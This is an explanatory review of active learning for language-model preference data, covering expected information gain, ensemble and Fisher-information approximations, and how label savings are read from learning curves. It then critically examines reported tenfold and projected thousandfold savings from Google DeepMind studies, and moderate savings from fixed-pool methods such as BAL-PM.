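# How much label effort does information-gain selection save when collecting preference data for language models?

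## Preference labels, information gain and how a saving is measured

Developers usually first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on examples of good responses, and then adjust it using judgements of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Each of these judgements is a preference label, and the last stage is commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Preference labels are expensive because an annotator has to read a prompt and two responses, sometimes with specialist knowledge, to make a single binary choice.

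Most projects collect these labels by random selection. They draw prompts from a list, have the model write two responses to each, and send every pair to annotators regardless of what the model has already learned. In active learning, a branch of machine learning much older than today's language models, an algorithm scores unlabelled comparisons by how much the model would probably learn from a label on each, and annotators see only those with high scores. Since 2023, many studies have tested this idea on preference labels for language models, with results ranging from a tenfold saving to none. Some of this variation is real disagreement, but some arises because the studies select different things, approximate what the model would learn from a label in different ways, and count savings differently.

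### From a judgement to a trained model

Nearly all of this work rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns scores into choice probabilities. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that annotators prefer response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ with probability

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

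where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Only the gap between the two rewards matters. A gap of zero gives a coin flip, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 3 gives 95%.

A reward model is a network fitted to preference labels so that its scores can serve as $r$. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ averaged over the labels, where $y_w$ is the response the annotator preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. The network is often a copy of the language model with a final layer that outputs one number. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores, while a penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps it close to a reference model, normally the language model as it was before reinforcement learning.

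Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. The penalised objective has an exact solution: the best language model $\pi$ multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Turning that equation round expresses the reward through the language model itself,

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

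The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is hard to compute, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), again averaged over the labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

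The implicit reward is $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. If training has doubled a response's probability relative to the reference model, the response's implicit reward is $\beta \log 2$.

A reward model can be a small network on top of a large frozen one, so a research group can train ten of them and use their disagreements to choose which comparisons to label. Under DPO the reward is part of the full language model, so training ten takes far more compute.

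### What an algorithm can select

Selection can apply to prompts, to response pairs in a fixed pool, or to new candidate responses that the model writes.

*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) uses a fixed pool of pairs that annotators had already labelled. The experiment reveals a pair's label only after the algorithm picks that pair, so the study can use real human judgements without paying for new ones. A fixed pool also limits what selection can achieve, because any advantage over random selection must vanish by the time both have picked every pair and have the same training set.

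*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) draws prompts at random and selects only which responses to compare. For each prompt, Google's small Gemini Nano model generates 100 candidates, and the algorithm picks one of the 4,950 possible pairs. Because the responses are new, they have no existing human labels, so the annotator is simulated by a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro and fitted to human preference data.

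Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, combine elements of both. They sample a large batch of prompts, have the latest version of the model write one pair of responses per prompt, rank the pairs, and send only the top-ranked ones to GPT-4 for labels.

The studies differ in their random-selection baselines as well as their designs. Melo and colleagues compare against random rows from a pool, Dwaracherla and colleagues against two ordinary samples from the language model (which they call passive exploration), and Muldrew and colleagues against random prompts. Halving the labels relative to one of these baselines is therefore not equivalent to halving them relative to another.

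### Expected information gain

To choose, an algorithm needs a score. The one with the firmest theoretical footing is expected information gain. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, define it as the average fall in uncertainty about an unknown quantity that an experiment would bring. Here the experiment is one preference label, the unknown is the reward function, and the unit of uncertainty is the bit. A yes-or-no event of probability $p$ has entropy

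$$h(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 bit at $p = 0.5$, 0.47 bits at 0.1 or 0.9, and zero when the outcome is certain.

Information gain is defined as the entropy of the reward model's parameters before the label, minus their expected entropy after it. For a large network, nobody can compute either term, because the distribution over plausible parameter settings has no usable formula and entropies in so many dimensions are very hard to estimate even from samples. The second term would also require updating the model separately for each of the two possible labels of every candidate pair. Rainforth and colleagues call the quantity doubly intractable because it is a hard-to-compute average of a term that itself cannot be computed.

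Part of the difficulty disappears with a rearrangement that Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, put to use. Information is symmetric: what a label would reveal about the parameters equals what the parameters would reveal about the label. One can therefore do the sum over labels, which take only two values. Suppose $K$ reward models all fit the labels so far, and model $k$ predicts that annotators will prefer the first response with probability $p_k$. Then

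$$\text{expected information gain} = h\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} p_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} h(p_k),$$

the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions. The same quantity circulates under several names. Houlsby and colleagues call it BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, and *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) identifies it with mutual information and with an older committee-based method.

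An example with two reward models shows the effect of the subtraction. For pair A, one model predicts 0.1 and the other 0.9. For pair B, both predict 0.5. The average prediction is 0.5 for both pairs, so each has one bit of predictive entropy, and a rule that used only that entropy would score them equally. For pair A, each individual prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, which leaves 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information. For pair B, each has an entropy of 1 bit, which leaves 0 bits.

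One can check the figure by calculating how much the label on pair A reduces uncertainty about which reward model is right. Before the label, the two models are equally credible, so the uncertainty is one bit. If the annotator prefers the first response, the model that predicted 0.9 becomes nine times as credible as the other. A 90/10 split has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the label has removed 0.53 bits. On pair B, both models gave the same probabilities, so they remain equally credible whichever response the annotator prefers.

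Researchers call these two sorts of uncertainty epistemic and aleatoric. More labels would remove epistemic uncertainty, and pair A has a good deal of it. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the judgements themselves, as when two responses are equally good and annotators split evenly however many labels are collected. If the two reward models are right, pair B has only aleatoric uncertainty. Houlsby and colleagues point out that a rule based on predictive entropy alone does not distinguish the two and can keep selecting comparisons on which annotators are almost evenly split. The information in pair A would reach its maximum of one bit if the two predictions were 0 and 1, and noise in the labels lowers it.

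The zero for pair B depends on the two models used to compute it. If both have the same blind spot, they will agree because of it, and a comparison that annotators could have settled will score zero. Scores for similar pairs also can't simply be added. Suppose an algorithm picks two near-identical copies of pair A in one batch. Each scores 0.53 bits, but together they yield 0.74 rather than 1.06, because the first label already provides most of the information the second would. This matters in practice because annotation runs in large batches. Melo and colleagues give such redundant picks as one reason why earlier attempts at information-based selection did no better than chance.

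### The usual substitutes

The rearranged formula still requires a set of reward models that fairly represents the remaining uncertainty. The standard approach is to use an ensemble of several reward models, or several small heads on one shared model, trained from different starting points or otherwise kept different from one another. Melo and colleagues train small networks of a few million parameters each on top of a frozen language model, so the language model processes each response only once. Their uncertainty score is exactly the formula above with a finite $K$. A poor ensemble gives a poor score even when the formula is exact, and how well a few small heads can represent every reward function compatible with the data is an open question.

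Infomax, one of the methods that Dwaracherla and colleagues test, also uses an ensemble but scores pairs more simply. Their network takes an extra random input, and each value of that input produces a different reward function. Infomax draws several values, computes the predicted preference probability for every pair of candidates under each value, and selects the pair whose probabilities vary the most, measured by variance. It would also select pair A, since pair B has a variance of zero.

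Variance and information gain usually rank comparisons the same way, but not always. When the predictions lie close together, the information gain is roughly their variance divided by $2\bar p(1-\bar p)\ln 2$, where $\bar p$ is the average prediction. The same variance therefore gives more information when the average prediction is near 0 or 1. Predictions of 0.4 and 0.6 give 0.03 bits, while predictions of 0.01 and 0.21, which have the same variance, give 0.09 bits. Dwaracherla and colleagues worry that infomax will use labels to learn the exact reward of a response already known to be poor. They prefer double Thompson sampling, which compares the top-ranked responses of two randomly drawn reward models.

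A third approach does without the ensemble. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, treat the reward as a weighted sum of the features in the network's last layer. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model then becomes ordinary logistic regression, for which statisticians worked out the design of experiments long ago. Write $z_i$ for the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses in pair $i$, and $p_i$ for the predicted preference probability. The Fisher information matrix, which measures how tightly a set of labels pins down the weights, is

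$$\mathcal{I} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, z_i z_i^{\top}.$$

A pair contributes a lot if its responses differ in their features and the outcome is uncertain. D-optimal design selects the set of pairs that maximizes the determinant of $\mathcal{I}$. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains that a larger determinant means a smaller confidence ellipsoid around the estimated weights.

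The link to information gain runs through the logarithm. With enough labels the uncertainty about the weights is approximately Gaussian with covariance $\mathcal{I}^{-1}$, and up to a constant the entropy of a Gaussian is half the log-determinant of its covariance. Raising the log-determinant of $\mathcal{I}$ therefore lowers the entropy. For one new pair the gain works out at

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + p(1-p)\, z^{\top}\mathcal{I}^{-1}z\right)$$

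bits, where $z^{\top}\mathcal{I}^{-1}z$ is the current variance of the estimated reward gap between the two responses. A pair like B, with $p = 0.5$, scores well if earlier labels leave the gap poorly known and badly if they have already fixed it near zero. This holds only if $\mathcal{I}$ includes those earlier labels. Shen and colleagues test versions with and without them.

The formula requires $p$, which depends on the weights that the labels are supposed to reveal, so in practice developers use the current reward model's estimate. Rainforth and colleagues object that a single estimate ignores the remaining uncertainty about those weights. The algebra also holds only while the features stay fixed. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) makes this assumption explicit by freezing the network and training only a linear reward head, which allows firm mathematical bounds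 but differs from how developers normally fine-tune.

### Looser stand-ins

Researchers using DPO often want a score that needs neither an ensemble nor a separate reward model. Muldrew and colleagues use two. One is response entropy, the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over responses sampled from the language model, which is high when the model could answer a prompt in many ways. A request for a poem about the sea has high response entropy, while a request for the capital of France has almost none. This difference does not directly show whether the model would rank two poems as an annotator would. Muldrew and colleagues acknowledge that entropy alone does not capture how well the model reflects the annotator's preferences.

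This entropy is easy to confuse with $h(p)$, the entropy of the predicted label, which measures uncertainty about which of two given responses will be preferred. Shen and colleagues say that Muldrew and colleagues select pairs whose predicted preference is closest to 0.5, but the entropy Muldrew and colleagues use is calculated over responses and doesn't involve predicting a preference.

The other score is the implicit reward margin, $|\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2)|$, and Muldrew and colleagues favour pairs where it is large. A large margin means a confident prediction, so this rule favours the opposite kind of pair from a rule that selects uncertain outcomes. They justify it with the DPO gradient, which weights each label by $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))$, so the weight is larger when the implicit reward ranked the pair wrongly. With a margin of 4, a label that contradicts the model's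 prediction gets a weight of 0.98.

A label that confirms the model's confident ranking gets a weight of only 0.02. At a margin of zero, the weight is 0.5 whichever response the annotator prefers, so a large margin gives a higher expected weight only if the model's confident rankings are wrong more than half the time. This doesn't show that selecting large-margin pairs fails, because the size of a training step also depends on other factors, such as how different the two responses are. But it does show that the rule relies on the model being confidently wrong. Expected information gain is high when several plausible reward models disagree about a pair, which a single margin cannot show.

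### Reading a saving off two curves

Researchers test any selection score in broadly the same way. They train one model on labels chosen by the score and another on labels chosen at random, then plot each model's performance against the number of labels. Evans, Adams and Anagnostopoulos (2014), in *Targeting Optimal Active Learning via Example Quality*, distinguish two ways of comparing these learning curves. A vertical line at, say, 5,000 labels shows how much better the model trained on score-selected labels performs. A horizontal line at a chosen level of performance shows how many fewer labels the selective method needs to reach it.

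Only the horizontal reading gives a label saving. *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling* (2018) expresses it as a ratio, the number of labels required to reach a given error with random selection divided by the number required with active learning. In an example from *STREAMLINE* (2023), random selection requires 200 labels and active learning 100, so the ratio is 2. Other studies report the saving as a percentage. A reduction by a fraction $s$ corresponds to a ratio of $1/(1-s)$, so the 33% fewer labels that Melo and colleagues report on one dataset is a ratio of about 1.5, and their 68% on another is about 3.1. A 90% reduction is a ratio of 10. Percentages make differences between large savings look small, since going from 90% to 95% halves the labels again.

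The largest multiple in this literature also comes from a horizontal reading. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) use fewer than 20,000 labels to match the performance their baseline reaches with 200,000. The baseline collects all its labels on responses from the starting model before fitting a reward model and training. Since the new algorithm differs from this baseline in more than how it selects pairs, the ratio reflects the combined effect of selection and the other differences. Asghari and colleagues also recommend plotting labels on a logarithmic axis, where a constant multiple appears as a constant horizontal distance. A linear axis squeezes the early part of both curves, where small label counts produce large multiples, against the left edge.

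A label saving stated as a single multiple can mislead because it applies to only one level of performance. *Stream-Based Active Learning with Cooperative Neural Networks for Data-Efficient Partial Inverse Design* (2026) provides an example from engineering, though its labels concern car parts rather than preferences. To explain 96% of the variance in the target, random selection needed 30,000 labels and active learning needed 15,000. For 97%, they needed 40,000 and 20,000. Random selection did not reach 98% within 100,000 labels, so there is no ratio at that level. The choice of metric also mattered. Active learning with about 76,000 labels had a larger average absolute error than the best random result, which used 60,000.

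A percentage saving is also ambiguous unless its baseline is stated. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review of active learning in ecology, found an average reduction of 64% over seven studies with a random baseline, and warned that large collections full of near-duplicate images inflate such figures. On such data, a small random sample would do nearly as well as the full set, so a reduction measured against labelling everything includes savings that random selection would also have achieved. Preference datasets with many similar prompts can inflate savings in the same way.

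Many studies of preference labels report only the vertical reading, usually as a win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the trained model's response to a reference model's response. Converting a gain in win rate into a label saving requires the random-selection curve, because the saving depends on how steep that curve is. Suppose selected labels give a win rate 3 points higher than the same number of random ones. If random selection gains 3 points with every doubling of its labels, it needs twice as many to catch up, a saving of 50%. If it gains 6 points per doubling, it needs only 1.4 times as many, a saving of 29%. If it gains 1 point per doubling, it needs eight times as many. If its curve has already levelled off, no number of random labels will match the higher win rate.

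Measurement error makes the conversion less reliable where the curve is flat. A win rate from 1,000 yes-or-no verdicts has a standard error of about 1.6 points. On a curve that rises 1 point per doubling of labels, that error corresponds to a factor of three in labels. Muldrew and colleagues report that their selection rules raise the win rate by 1–6% on average. A gain in that range could correspond to a trivial saving or a very large one, depending on the slope of the random-selection curve at that point.

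## Tenfold savings in online collection

The largest reported savings come from two Google DeepMind studies that share several authors. In 2024, Dwaracherla and colleagues matched the performance that random selection reached with 30,000 labels, using about a tenth as many. Asghari and colleagues reported another tenfold saving in March 2026 and projected a thousandfold saving at larger scale. Both teams collected labels online, meaning the learner updates after each small batch and uses what it has learned to choose the next comparisons. The methods tested in the 2024 study differ mainly in how they choose comparisons, whereas in the 2026 study the language model also learns as the labels arrive.

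### Four ways to choose two responses

Dwaracherla and colleagues keep the language model, Gemini Nano, fixed and train only a reward model. In each round they take 32 random prompts from Anthropic's public dataset of requests for help, choose two responses to each, and collect 32 labels from the simulated annotator. They then train the reward model for some steps and use it to guide the choice of responses in the next round. The reward model is a small network with two hidden layers of 128 units, and its input is Gemini Nano's representation of a prompt and response. For methods that need a measure of uncertainty, they train an ensemble of ten of these networks. Larger ensembles brought only marginal improvements.

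To test a method, the team has Gemini Nano write 100 responses to each of 2,048 new prompts, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The win rate is the average probability that the simulated annotator prefers this pick to an ordinary Gemini Nano response. This best-of-100 procedure stands in for reinforcement learning, whose results depend heavily on tuning. Each reported curve averages five runs with different random seeds.

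The team tests three rules against passive exploration, the random baseline of two ordinary samples. Boltzmann exploration uses a single reward model and no measure of uncertainty. It samples 100 candidates and draws two, each with probability proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is the candidate's score and $\tau$ is a temperature. An extra point of reward makes a candidate 2.7 times as likely to be drawn at $\tau = 1$ and 22,000 times as likely at $\tau = 0.1$. The team tried temperatures from 0.0001 to 1,000 and low ones worked best, so the best version of Boltzmann exploration nearly always compares the responses that the reward model currently scores highest.

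Infomax applies its variance rule to 100 candidates as well, with 30 draws from the ten reward models.

Double Thompson sampling works as follows:

1. Sample 100 candidate responses.
2. Draw one of the ten reward models at random and take the candidate it scores highest.
3. Draw a reward model again and take the candidate that this one scores highest.
4. If both draws give the same candidate, repeat step 3. After 30 failures, take a random candidate as the second response.

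Suppose six of the ten reward models rank candidate A highest, three rank B highest and one ranks C highest. Double Thompson sampling then compares A with B about 71% of the time, A with C about 22%, and B with C the rest of the time. The other 97 candidates get no labels. Suppose the reward models also disagree sharply about two mediocre candidates, D and E, though none ranks either first. Infomax may well select this pair, since a label on it carries a lot of information. Double Thompson sampling will not select it, because no answer about D and E could change which response is best.

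Double Thompson sampling performed best of the four. To match the win rate that passive exploration reached with 30,000 labels, it needed an order of magnitude fewer, or roughly 3,000. Infomax did very well in the early rounds but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suspect that it used labels on pairs like D and E. These results make it hard to equate information gain with label savings, because the tenfold saving came from a rule designed to forgo some information.

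Part of the saving comes from comparing promising responses more often. The win rate depends on how well the reward model picks out the best of 100 responses, and random pairs provide little evidence about that. A random pair includes at least one of the top five candidates only 10% of the time, and includes two of them 0.2% of the time. Any rule that concentrates on promising responses will do better, with or without a measure of uncertainty. Boltzmann exploration is therefore an important control. It was the best of the methods that used a single reward model, but double Thompson sampling still beat it by a wide margin.

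The team also tested whether the ensemble's disagreement was informative. Suppose a single reward model predicts a 0.5 probability that an annotator will prefer the first response in a pair, while an ensemble contains one model that predicts 0.1 and another that predicts 0.9. Both give the same odds for the next label. But the single model gives a probability of 0.125 that three annotators in a row will prefer the first response, while the ensemble gives 0.365, because it allows for the possibility that annotators clearly favor one response but it is not yet known which. In tests of such joint predictions after 40,000 labels, the ensemble was much better than the single model at predicting several labels together, though the two predicted individual labels about equally well.

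The tenfold saving may be inflated because the reward model trains only on the latest 3,200 labels. Double Thompson sampling needed roughly 3,000 labels to match the 30,000-label baseline, so nearly all of its labels were still available for reuse. After 30,000 labels, passive exploration had dropped almost 90% of its own, although they still had some influence on the network's weights. If it had trained on all its labels, it might have needed fewer than 30,000 to perform as well.

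### Online learning and selection in the 2026 study

Asghari and colleagues start from a nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's open model family. They draw 200,000 training prompts from an internal collection that covers writing, coding, mathematics, summarisation and other tasks, a far wider range than in most work on this question. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and fitted to real human feedback simulates the annotator, labelling responses in batches of 64. The win rate is the average probability, over 1,000 further prompts, that the simulated annotator prefers the trained model's response to the starting model's.

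They compare four algorithms:

| | Model that writes the responses | Choice of pair | Nudge in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | The starting model | Two ordinary samples | No |
| Periodic RLHF | A model retrained every 25,600 labels | Two ordinary samples | No |
| Online RLHF | The current model, updated every 64 labels | Two at random from sixteen | Yes |
| Information-directed exploration | The current model, updated every 64 labels | Infomax over sixteen, with 100 ensemble members | Yes |

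The tenfold figure, fewer than 20,000 labels against 200,000, compares the bottom row of the table with the top row. Earlier steps down the table change the responses and the training, and only the last step adds information gain.

Online learning can save labels without any selection. As a language model improves, its responses become unlike those of the starting model, and a reward model trained only on the earlier responses has to extrapolate to the new ones. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) described online RLHF as widely reported to outperform offline RLHF by a large margin. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses DPO in a simplified setting and proves that, with large enough batches, a learner that keeps labelling its own latest responses converges exponentially in the number of rounds. In that setting, any learner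 restricted to the starting model's responses converges more slowly, with a sharp gap in the total labels needed.

The online algorithms in the 2026 study also get more training from each label. Offline RLHF trains the language model on one ordinary pair of responses per prompt, in both orders. Online RLHF trains on the labelled pair and also on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the sixteen candidates. It then trains the same way on another 64 prompts without requesting labels for them. This extra training requires more computation, and a developer could use it without choosing comparisons by information gain.

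The nudge in the table keeps online training from collapsing. In each pair, a response's training signal is its predicted probability of winning minus one half. If the better response has a predicted probability of 0.8, it gets +0.3 and the other gets −0.3. Earlier online algorithms improved for a while on signals like these and then got much worse. Asghari and colleagues add a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every signal. A constant of 0.01 would change the two signals to +0.31 and −0.29. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate also avoids the collapse, but both reduce performance. The offline baseline trains without the nudge, so the tenfold figure includes any gain from the nudge.

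Online RLHF is the right baseline for measuring the effect of selection. It uses the same sixteen candidates and the same language model training steps as information-directed exploration, but it sends the simulated annotator two of the sixteen at random. Information-directed exploration also uses a slightly larger network to turn the language model's representation into a score. The team found that this larger network did not improve the other algorithms, so it probably explains little of the difference in results.

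One of the study's examples, a prompt asking whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative, shows how selection could help here. Among the sixteen candidate answers, the pair with the lowest variance is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a label on those two would teach the model almost nothing about the right answer. The pair with the highest variance is "positive" and "Neutral." A random draw from sixteen short answers will often produce a pair like the first. The chosen pair is also used to train the language model directly, so a comparison between two different answers may help both the language model and the reward model.

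Information-directed exploration reaches higher win rates than online RLHF, but Asghari and colleagues state a label saving only against offline RLHF. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review of the study, likewise reports that periodic and plain online RLHF help but do not close the gap. At any one level of performance, the tenfold saving is the saving from learning online multiplied by the further saving from selection, and the total does not show how large each one is. If online RLHF needed 100,000 labels to reach the level that offline RLHF reaches with 200,000, online learning would account for a factor of 2 and selection for a factor of 5. If online RLHF needed only 40,000, online learning would account for a factor of 5 and selection for a factor of 2.

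Periodic RLHF can't answer the question, because its schedule limits how many labels it could have saved. It produces its first model after 25,600 labels, all on the starting model's responses, so until then it is the same as offline RLHF. The first model to benefit from labels on newer responses comes after 51,200 labels. Even if that model matched offline RLHF with 200,000 labels, the saving would be a factor of 3.9. Shorter periods would raise this limit, but each period requires training a reward model and a language model from scratch.

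### A measurement by another group

Outside Google, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) directly compared selection with online learning in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*. They used open Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, each fine-tuned to summarise Reddit posts. Their random baseline is online DPO, in which the latest version of the language model writes two responses, a reward model simulating the annotator labels them, and the language model updates. Their own method, SEA, samples a larger set of candidates and uses an ensemble to choose which two to compare.

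SEA needed between a fifth and a half as many labels as the online baseline, depending on the win rate used for the comparison. The paper gives only this range, not a separate figure for each model size. SEA beat the baseline at all three sizes, and also when two other training methods were used in place of DPO, though its advantage was largest with DPO.

Other selection methods became less effective as the models grew. Liu and colleagues reran the method of Muldrew and colleagues, which picks pairs by implicit reward margin, in the same online system. It saved a significant number of labels at 1 billion parameters, fewer at 2.8 billion, and almost none at 6.9 billion. XPO, which adds an exploration bonus to the DPO loss, gave a small improvement at 1 billion and did worse than the random baseline at the larger sizes. The comparison covers only one task and one model family, but all the methods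 used the same annotator and software, so it is more informative than a comparison across papers.

Selection accounts for only part of SEA's two- to fivefold saving. SEA also trains the language model on additional pairs labeled by its ensemble, which takes no annotator time. Liu and colleagues separated the two effects in an ablation at 1 billion parameters. Selection without the ensemble's extra labels beat random online collection, and adding those labels improved the result further. The order was the same when the reward model picked the best of several responses at test time. They also ran a version that, like the 2024 Google DeepMind experiment, trained only the reward model and left the language model fixed. It stopped improving once the reward model converged, because a reward model can only choose among responses that the language model can write.

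They also compared three ways of choosing the pair. The first is double Thompson sampling. The second picks the pair with the largest variance in the predicted reward gap, which is close to infomax. The third, SEA's own rule, combines the two by picking the first response as Thompson sampling would, then pairing it with the response that makes the outcome of the comparison most uncertain.

The ranking depended on the measure. Double Thompson sampling was best when the responses shown during collection matter, as they do when a company asks its users to compare two answers. With paid annotators, only the final model matters, and double Thompson sampling came last, behind the pure uncertainty rule and SEA's rule, which did best. Liu and colleagues think it came last because it tends to compare two responses of similarly high quality. Such pairs leave less to explore and produce a smaller gradient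 in the DPO loss.

So the rule behind the tenfold saving of 2024 was the weakest of the three once the language model was also learning from the comparisons. Asghari and colleagues use infomax in their 2026 algorithm, although it had fallen far behind in the earlier experiment. One possible reason is that an improving language model writes fewer poor candidates, so infomax uses fewer labels on them. A ranking of selection rules from one training set-up seems to be a poor guide to their ranking in another.

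### The projected thousandfold saving

Asghari and colleagues expect their algorithm with a million labels to match offline RLHF with a billion. They get this by fitting a curve to the win rates of each method and extending it:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}.$$

Here $w(n)$ is the win rate after $n$ labels, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. $a$ is the number of labels at which the formula gives a win rate of 50%, and $b$ sets how fast the curve rises after that. Each tenfold increase in labels multiplies the loss rate, $1 - w$, by $10^{-b}$. For example, it reduces a loss rate of 40% to 32% if $b$ is 0.1, and to 24% if $b$ is 0.22.

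Write $b_e$ for the exponent of information-directed exploration and $b_o$ for that of offline RLHF. Setting the two win rates equal gives

$$\left(\frac{n_o}{a_o}\right)^{b_o} = \left(\frac{n_e}{a_e}\right)^{b_e},$$

so the number of offline labels needed grows as $n_e^{\,b_e/b_o}$. If the saving is tenfold at 20,000 labels, then at $n$ labels it is

$$10 \times \left(\frac{n}{20{,}000}\right)^{b_e/b_o - 1}.$$

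For the saving to grow from tenfold to 1,000-fold as the number of labels increases 50-fold, from 20,000 to a million, $b_e$ has to be about 2.18 times $b_o$. The saving depends exponentially on this ratio, so small errors in the ratio change the projection a great deal. The table shows the projection for several values of $b_o$, with $b_e$ held at 0.218 and the saving at 20,000 labels held at tenfold. The exponent values are illustrative, but only their ratio affects the result.

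| Offline exponent $b_o$ | Projected saving at a million labels |
|---|---|
| 0.08 | 8,500 times |
| 0.09 | 2,600 times |
| 0.10 | 1,000 times |
| 0.11 | 470 times |
| 0.12 | 240 times |

Changing the offline exponent by 10% in either direction gives projections ranging from 470 to 2,600. Such a change would be hard to see in the data. If offline RLHF has a loss rate of 35% at 200,000 labels, exponents of 0.10 and 0.11 imply win rates at 20,000 labels that differ by one percentage point. A one-point error at one end of the curve is therefore enough to halve the projected saving.

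The projection also applies the formula far outside the experiment's range. The experiment had 200,000 training prompts, so a million labels is five times as many as any run could collect, and a billion is 5,000 times as many. The formula assumes that both methods keep improving towards a win rate of 100% at a constant rate on a logarithmic scale. In the 2024 study, every method's curve appeared to level off within the experiment, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed to the limited capacity of their small reward models. If information-directed exploration levels off in the same way, the saving will stop growing. If offline RLHF levels off first, the multiple becomes infinite, but this would reflect the baseline's limits more than the value of choosing labels well.

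The second possibility is plausible, since Asghari and colleagues themselves cite evidence that ordinary RLHF gains little from large increases in preference data. A flat baseline inflates the multiple. In the table, the projected saving grows as the offline exponent falls. The Weekly Salt raises a more basic objection, that the thousandfold figure comes from fitted curves and not from a measurement. It finds solid evidence for better data efficiency within the simulation, but much weaker evidence that the same scaling would hold with real annotators or stronger models.

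### Simulated annotators and missing details

In each of the Google DeepMind experiments, a reward model, not a person, labelled the training comparisons, and the same model then judged the result. A method that learns this model's preferences faster will also learn its errors faster, and both will raise the win rate. The reward model in the 2024 study agreed with the human label on about 75% of held-out comparisons. Some of the disagreement is unavoidable because people disagree with one another, but some is presumably error that human annotators would not reward.

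The simulation also makes reward modeling easier because the simulated annotators draw their labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, the same formula the learners assume when they fit their reward models and estimate their uncertainty. Real annotators may not follow it. Such a mismatch would probably hurt selection more than random collection, because the selection algorithm uses its own estimates to choose comparisons.

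Both teams took some care to be realistic. They built their simulated annotators on much larger models than the ones they trained, so the learner cannot simply reproduce the annotator's reward function. In the 2024 study, the annotator would give the same pair the same label twice only about 62% of the time, so the savings do not depend on noiseless answers. Liu and colleagues used an annotator without randomness in their main experiments, and the learning curves became noticeably more erratic when they replaced it with GPT-4o-mini as a judge.

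The 2026 result is difficult to check independently because Asghari and colleagues say they do not intend to give enough detail to reproduce it. They describe the structure of the algorithms but leave out settings such as the size of the nudge, and the prompts come from an internal collection. They also developed all four algorithms by trial and error, so the size of the gap depends partly on how much effort went into the offline baseline. Dwaracherla and colleagues' earlier study passed peer review and was presented in 2024 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The 2026 study appears to exist only as a preprint, with no published replication. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, released their code, so other groups can rerun the comparison that produced the two- to fivefold saving.

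## Moderate savings when reward models learn from a fixed pool

The evidence for savings of a third to two thirds comes mainly from Melo and colleagues, whose method, BAL-PM, chooses from a fixed pool of human-labelled comparisons. Results from a fixed pool are easier to interpret than results from online collection. The language model stays the same throughout, so the methods differ only in which labels the reward model learns from.

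Three further studies draw on the statistical theory of experimental design. Their selection methods all beat random selection, but two of the studies do not report a label saving, and the third reports a much larger saving on an unusually easy task.

### Why high-scoring pairs repeat one another

The pool in the BAL-PM experiments holds 92,858 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, from the TL;DR dataset. Each run starts with 320 labels and adds 320 at a time until it has about 24,000, retraining the ensemble from scratch after every batch. The ensemble's members, called adapters, have hidden layers of 2,048 and 256 units and sit on top of a frozen language model with 7 billion parameters.

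The BALD baseline, which computes the expected information gain of every pair and selects the top 320 for labeling, did no better than random selection on the Reddit data. A 2022 study had found the same. Melo and colleagues attribute the result to repeated posts. The pool covers only about 14,000 distinct posts, so each post has six or seven comparisons on average. When an ensemble's predictions disagree about one pair of summaries, they often disagree about other summaries of the same post. About 30% of the prompts in a typical BALD batch were repeats, and the first batch contained some posts more than ten times.

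The score can't prevent this because it measures each pair's value as if no other pair were about to be labeled, as with the two copies of pair A earlier. An exact solution would score whole batches at once, but there are about $10^{925}$ ways to choose 320 pairs from this pool. Melo and colleagues consider even the standard approximations too slow at this scale.

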